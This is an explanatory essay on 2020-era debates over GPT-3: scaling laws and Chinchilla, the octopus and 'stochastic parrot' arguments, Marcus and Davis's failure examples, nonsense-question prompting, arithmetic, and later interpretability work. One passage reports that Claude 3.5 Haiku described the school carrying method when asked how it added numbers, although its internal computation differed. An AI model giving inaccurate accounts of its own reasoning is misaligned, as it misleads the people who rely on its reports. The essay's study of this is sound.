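The 2020 scaling laws needed a major correction on how to use additional computation. They implied that a laboratory with ten times the computation should use about 5.4 times as many parameters and only 1.9 times as much text. In 2022, researchers at DeepMind found that the two should grow equally, by about 3.2 times each. They demonstrated this with Chinchilla, a model with 70 billion parameters. It was trained with about the same computation as a model four times its size, but on more than four times as much text, and it performed better.

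Chinchilla was trained on about 20 tokens of text per parameter, compared with 1.7 for GPT-3. With the same computation, OpenAI could have trained a model of about 50 billion parameters on roughly a trillion tokens and probably got a better one. *Extrapolating GPT-N performance* had followed the earlier scaling laws and described the 300 billion tokens that OpenAI used for each of its eight models as "inefficiently much data". This was true of the small models, but the largest had far too little. The contradiction that LessWrong readers had noticed near GPT-3's scale came largely from the same error, because under the earlier laws the amount of training text grew too slowly as models were scaled up.

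The correction supported the broad scaling hypothesis, which had always included data and computation, but it ended the rapid growth in parameter counts that Hacker News users had expected. Gwern predicted in 2022 that PaLM, a Google model with 540 billion parameters, would be the largest model that uses every parameter for every token.

Some of the most visible later progress owed little to model size. In a 2022 review, Gwern predicted that the large companies would be too afraid of bad publicity to give the public direct access to their models. Gwern later called this the review's most important wrong prediction and attributed its failure to the success of ChatGPT, which OpenAI launched that November. Gwern described ChatGPT as a somewhat improved InstructGPT with a more convenient web page. InstructGPT was a version of GPT-3 that OpenAI had trained further to follow instructions, which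 made it easier to use without making it larger.

Nostalgebraist's 2021 post correctly predicted that larger models would be "highly impactful" and would automate routine work with language. It wrongly predicted that they would stay weak at abstract reasoning and that little would come of it. Language models have since proved mathematical conjectures that had been open for decades. But those models also had training that GPT-3 lacked, including reinforcement learning on problems with checkable answers, and they write out long chains of reasoning before they reply. Their success therefore doesn't show that making GPT-3 larger would have been enough.

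Even the gains from size depended on other work. *Scaling is Subtler than it Seems* (2026) lists several requirements for a larger model to do better, including a training method that stays stable as the model grows. Simpler methods often became unstable, and large-scale training became practical only with a newer method called Adam. According to the post, most of that research is now done, and the biggest remaining challenge is the engineering needed to keep a huge training run working.

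## Whether GPT-3 understood anything or only imitated text

Many programmers on Hacker News thought GPT-3 didn't understand anything because it computes which tokens are likely to come next. One user wrote in August 2020 that it could compute the probability of the next token, "and that's all". On this view, a program trained on enough text will write fluently whether or not it grasps what the words refer to, so its fluency isn't evidence that it means anything. Readers supply the meaning themselves, because good English normally comes from someone who meant something by it.

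That describes GPT-3's output but doesn't explain how the model arrives at the probabilities. Gwern's case for scaling assumed that good enough prediction would require understanding, so the sceptics needed a separate argument for why text could not teach meaning. Two computational linguists published one that July.

### The octopus

*Climbing towards NLU* (Bender and Koller, 2020) argued that a system trained only on the form of language "has a priori no way to learn meaning". Form is the visible or audible part of language, such as marks on a page. The paper defined meaning as the relation between expressions and communicative intents, which are what people use the expressions to convey. Understanding an expression means working out the intent from it. Intents are about something outside language, so text contains the expressions but not the intents.

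They illustrated this with two English speakers, A and B, stranded on separate islands and connected by a telegraph cable. An octopus taps the cable. It knows no English but is very good at statistics, and it learns to predict B's replies. Then it cuts the cable and answers in B's place. Small talk goes well. When A sends instructions for a coconut catapult, the octopus gets away with "Cool idea, great job!", which B often wrote. Later, a bear attacks A, who asks how to make a weapon out of some sticks. The octopus cannot connect the words to any sticks or bears, so it has no useful advice. Listening for longer would not have helped, because the argument doesn't depend on the amount of text.

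A Hacker News user linked to Bender and Koller's paper in the August thread. Its conclusion is narrower than it sounds because it depends on the definition of meaning. *The Dangers of Underclaiming* (2021) accepts the proof under some mainstream definitions but not all. If a word's meaning includes its relations to other words, text contains some of that meaning, and Bender and Koller agreed that language models had probably learned "something about meaning". They also limited their argument to systems trained on form alone. Photographs paired with text, or records of whether a conversation had succeeded, could conceivably supply the missing meaning.

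Bender and Koller made one easily tested prediction. They prompted GPT-2 with "Three plus five equals", got five wrong continuations, and wrote that the problem was beyond GPT-2 and, they would argue, "any pure LM". OpenAI had already refuted the broader claim by the time the paper appeared, since GPT-3 was also a pure language model and could add two-digit numbers.

The main argument is harder to refute. Bender and Koller discussed translation systems that learn from separate texts in two languages, with no translations to compare. They wrote that if such systems became accurate enough, this would seem to contradict their conclusion, but then suggested that accurate translation might not require understanding. If critics can reclassify any success in this way, no performance will count as evidence against their argument. A Hacker News user similarly thought GPT-3's results meant either that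 tasks that had seemed to need meaning need only form, or that form and meaning are more closely related than people had thought.

### Where "stochastic parrot" comes from

Hacker News users expressed the sceptical view through the "Chinese room", the philosopher John Searle's 1980 story of a person who answers questions in Chinese by following a rulebook, without knowing the language. People now often summarise that view by calling language models "stochastic parrots", but the phrase came later. It comes from *On the Dangers of Stochastic Parrots*, which Bender, Gebru and colleagues published in March 2021. According to Sánchez García and Gasser, in *Stochastic Parrots*, they submitted the paper in October 2020, two months after the August thread.

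Bender, Gebru and colleagues described a language model as "haphazardly stitching together sequences of linguistic forms" from its training data, without reference to meaning. Much of their paper is about other problems, such as biased training data and text that nobody is accountable for. But they went further than the octopus argument on understanding by denying that a model's text is grounded in "any model of the world". Researchers can test that claim by looking for a model of the world inside a network.

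### The dry cleaner and the bathing suit

In August 2020, Hacker News users argued about GPT-3's specific failures in a thread on *GPT-3, Bloviator*, an article by Gary Marcus and Ernest Davis, New York University professors and long-standing critics of neural networks. Marcus and Davis (2020) reported that OpenAI had not given them access, so a colleague had run their prompts.

In one prompt, the narrator has left some clothes at the dry cleaner's, has not yet collected them, and asks where they are. GPT-3 continued, "I have a lot of clothes." Marcus and Davis concluded that it had evaded the question and failed to keep track of an object. In another prompt, a defence lawyer due in court finds that their suit trousers are stained, but has a clean, stylish French bathing suit. In GPT-3's continuation, the lawyer wears it to court, where a bailiff shows them in. Marcus and Davis pointed out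 that no real lawyer would consider this.

Commenters blamed Marcus and Davis's prompts. GPT-3 continues documents, they argued, and nothing in these prompts indicated that the reader wanted a correct answer. A writer who mentions an expensive bathing suit just before a court hearing is probably setting up a joke, and some users expected the story to continue as it did in GPT-3's version. This is a good defence in the bathing suit example, because GPT-3 was continuing a story and Marcus and Davis judged it as if it were giving advice.

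The defence works less well for the dry cleaner example. When one user put the problem in question-and-answer form, GPT-3 did answer the question, but its answer, "They are in the dryer," seems to refer to a tumble dryer rather than a dry cleaner's.

Other users replied that a system with real understanding would depend less on wording. *GPT-3, Bloviator* describes how GPT-3 continued a story about drinking cranberry juice mixed with a little grape juice by writing "You are now dead", but correctly called the mixture safe when the question was multiple choice. Marcus and Davis objected that nobody can know in advance which wording will work. That is a serious objection for anyone who wants to rely on the answers, but the example is weak evidence for or against understanding. The question had only two options, so a guess would have been right half the time, and one continuation cannot show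 how often GPT-3 would have said the drinker died.

Relying on single samples was a problem throughout the dispute because GPT-3's output varied from one run to the next. Marcus and Davis printed one continuation per prompt. In their example about stirring lemonade with a cigarette, the continuation turned to the history of a cremation company. A Hacker News user ran the same opening again and got a continuation in which the cigarette burned a hole in the tablecloth.

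People rely on context too. One commenter remarked that someone who walked into an office and recited these prompts would get a baffled reply. GPT-3 had to infer from a few lines whether a prompt came from a novel, a joke or an exam, so its sensitivity to genre is little evidence of whether it understood the text.

This excuse did not apply to another user's experiment, because the prompt made its purpose plain. Marcus and Davis had also asked GPT-3 how to get a wide table through a doorway, and it had proposed sawing the door in half. The user gave GPT-3 their article up to the point where they explain what is wrong with this answer, and had it write the rest of the explanation. GPT-3 copied the critical tone, objecting in one attempt that a saw is not a living room, but it did not find the mistake.

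### Can the prompt defence fail?

If GPT-3's defenders can always say that an untried prompt might have worked, no failure can count against it. Arram Sabeti (2020) acknowledged in *Teaching GPT-3 to Identify Nonsense* that a good answer proves GPT-3 can do something, but a bad one doesn't prove that it can't. A user in the August thread complained that such reasoning could justify any output. The defence becomes testable if someone chooses the prompt first and then counts every answer.

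Nonsense questions from Kevin Lacker, a software engineer, led to an approximate test of this kind. *Giving GPT-3 a Turing Test* (Lacker, 2020) used OpenAI's standard question-and-answer prompt, which contained five sensible questions with correct answers. GPT-3 correctly answered that a giraffe has two eyes, but it also answered that the sun has one and a foot has two, that a pencil weighs more than a toaster, and that Queen Elizabeth I was president of the United States in 1600. Asked which number comes before 10,000, it answered "Nine thousand and ninety-nine". Lacker observed that GPT-3 could not call a question nonsense, but warned that his prompt had given it no example of doing so.

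Nick Cammarata of OpenAI then added an instruction to answer "yo be real" to nonsense, with two examples, and GPT-3 began rejecting Lacker's questions. Sabeti tried a longer version on new questions. GPT-3 rejected 14 of the 15 nonsense questions and accepted 29 of the 36 sensible ones. Five of the seven sensible questions it rejected were ones nobody could be expected to answer, such as the password to Larry Page's email.

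These results refute the claim that GPT-3 could not tell sense from nonsense, but they also show how much it relied on surface wording. It rejected a question about how a hard drive works, apparently because both "how" questions in the prompt were nonsense. Sabeti added two sensible ones and then counted the question as a success. He also rewrote his nonsense examples as sensible questions, and GPT-3 rejected six of the eight, including "Why does Hawaii have so many rainbows?" He left these out of his totals. He had kept rephrasing the questions that failed, which inflates the failure rate, but a person who understood the instruction would reject almost none of them.

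Davis suspected that GPT-3 was separating common questions from unusual ones. Davis (2022) added "I don't know" as a third permitted answer and published every question he tried. GPT-3 answered "I don't know" when he asked whether someone can put a tomato on their driver's license. It tried to answer seven questions and got five right. Davis judged it better than chance at telling the three categories apart but "certainly not reliable", and noted that his sample was very small.

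So the defence holds for many of the published failures, but a good prompt did not make GPT-3 dependable. Further training later removed some of the need for careful wording. A post on a Columbia University statistics blog, *is open ai cooking the books on gpt 3* (2022), describes a retest after OpenAI had trained GPT-3 to follow instructions. The earlier version had invented explanations for a meaningless correlation involving Donald Trump's tweets, while the newer one replied every time that there was no known reason for it. But famous failures are a poor test of later models, because OpenAI could have fixed the known examples one by one, a possibility raised in the post's title.

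### Was it adding or remembering?

Arithmetic was a cleaner test because every answer is either right or wrong. OpenAI's researchers gave GPT-3 2,000 random problems of each type, with solved examples in the prompt. It got 100% of two-digit additions right and 80.2% of three-digit ones. Its accuracy fell to 25–26% on four-digit additions and subtractions, and to 9–10% on five-digit ones. The next-largest model, with 13 billion parameters, got only about half of the two-digit additions right.

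The researchers checked whether GPT-3 had memorised the answers by searching its training data for the three-digit problems, written with either symbols or the words "plus" and "minus". They found 17 of the 2,000 additions and 2 of the 2,000 subtractions. GPT-3 also often failed to carry a 1, which they took as a sign that it was attempting the calculation rather than recalling a memorised table. An enthusiast in an online argument about AGI cited both findings as evidence that GPT-3 was doing arithmetic, if poorly.

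Readers on LessWrong were less sure. One pointed out that failing to carry is the mistake you would expect from a program that has memorised the single-digit sums and applies them column by column. Another noted that the search would miss sums in ordinary prose, such as a diet plan that adds 200 calories to 150.

The accuracy figures help to decide between these readings. Two random digits add up to 9 or less in 55 of 100 cases. A program that added each column correctly but never carried would therefore get 55% of two-digit sums right, 0.55² of three-digit sums, and so on:

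| Digits in each number | Expected accuracy without carrying | GPT-3's accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | 55% | 100% |
| 3 | 30% | 80% |
| 4 | 17% | 25–26% |
| 5 | 9% | 9–10% |

GPT-3 must have been carrying in short sums. By five digits it did no better than a program that never carried, although it may have made a different mixture of mistakes. It is unlikely to have memorised whole answers to three-digit sums. There are a million of them, and the search suggests that fewer than one in a hundred appeared in the training data in standard form. Even if the search missed many examples, memorisation would not explain 80% accuracy. The LessWrong reader may still have been right that GPT-3 had memorised the single-digit sums. Children memorise those too, then learn a method for combining them. GPT-3 had some such method, but it failed more often as the numbers got longer.

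### Signals, bodies and goals

Some Hacker News users answered the octopus argument by applying it to people. One argued that a brain receives only electrical signals from the eyes and ears, so if form cannot teach meaning, humans have no meanings either. But the brain's signals include sight and touch as well as words, and they come from the world that the words describe. A person can also act and see what happens, whereas GPT-3's output during training, as another user noted, had no effect on what it would read next.

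Others thought meaning might arise from form. In OpenAI's paper, GPT-3 was told that to "farduddle" means to jump up and down very fast, and then wrote a sentence about a little sister doing "crazy farduddles". One user defined understanding as being able to apply a word in a new context, and took this as a sign of it. A sceptic replied with the example of a code in which *a* stands for *p*, *c* for *r* and so on. Someone who knows the whole code can translate any message into the other letters and still not know what it is about. This is correct for a short code, but in a language the words for animals, foods and tools have thousands of relations to one another, and some of those match relations between the things themselves.

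A few users thought that understanding requires a body or goals, because a word gets its meaning from what an agent in the world is trying to do. A sceptic asked how anyone would connect a language model to a robot, and nobody in the thread gave a practical answer. The sceptic also conceded that researchers had no accepted test of understanding because they had no agreed definition of it.

### What later evidence changed

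Anthropic's study *On the Biology of a Large Language Model* (2025) traced how a later model, Claude 3.5 Haiku, adds 36 and 59. One set of components estimates the total, while another uses the final digits, 6 and 9, to work out that it ends in 5. The model combines the two results to get 95. Both sides of the 2020 dispute were partly right about this kind of system, because it calculates using memorised pieces. When asked how it had done the sum, Claude described the school method of carrying the 1, so a model's account of its own reasoning may be wrong even when its answer is right.

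Researchers have also looked directly for a "model of the world". They trained a small network called Othello-GPT to predict legal moves in the board game Othello, and found a representation of the board inside it. When they altered that representation, the predicted moves changed to match the new position. A game board is much simpler than the world, but the result refutes the general claim that a network trained to predict sequences can learn only which symbols tend to follow which.

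Marcus and Davis had described GPT-3's method as "a massive act of cutting and pasting", but a result from November 2026 showed that language models can do more than that. The start-up Physical Superintelligence proved the Aaronson-Ambainis conjecture, a long-open problem in quantum computing, with a system that ran an Anthropic model. The system could not have pasted in an existing proof, because there was none. Scott Aaronson wrote in *Aaronson-Ambainis Conjecture proved!* (2026) that the proof has a certificate from Lean, a program that checks every step. Lean does not supply missing meaning the way A did for the octopus, so the result cannot be attributed to a generous reader.

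The proof does not refute Bender and Koller, however, because mathematics can be checked by its form alone and today's models are not trained on text alone. *The Representational Alignment Hypothesis* (2026) challenges their argument about reference more directly. It reports that researchers can map the numerical representations of words in text-only models onto those of image models accurately enough to find the matching visual concept. *Can structural correspondences ground real world representational content in Large Language Models?* (2025) explains that some philosophers see such matching structure as an answer to the octopus argument. On this view, text had taught the octopus much of what a coconut is like, though it would still need some way to connect that structure to things in the world.

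One part of the argument now has a mathematical form. Cheng and Cotterell (2026), in *A Formal Limitation on Learning Human Language From Textual Corpora*, divided a listener's uncertainty about an intended meaning M, given only the utterance U, into two parts:

```
H(M | U) = H(M | U, C) + I(M; C | U)
```

The first part is the ambiguity that remains even when the listener knows the context C, and the second is the ambiguity that the context would clear up. If a builder shouts "Slab!", a listener cannot tell from the word alone that he wants someone to bring him one. No amount of training on text removes this limit, but it applies equally to a person who sees only the word. The context can also include earlier conversation, which a prompt can supply. Cheng and Cotterell also note that developers now train the most capable models on human judgements of their answers, which contain information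 about successful communication that plain text lacks.

Salvaggio (2026), in a close reading of the 2021 paper, called the parrot metaphor "increasingly contested" and noted that Bender and her co-author Margaret Mitchell had both published updates that year. Bender still disagrees with the enthusiasts. In *Artificial Intelligence*, Bender (2026) classed language models among "synthetic media generating machines" and argued that the term "artificial intelligence" has never referred to a coherent set of technologies. She objects to how people group and market these systems, and no proof or benchmark score could settle that objection.
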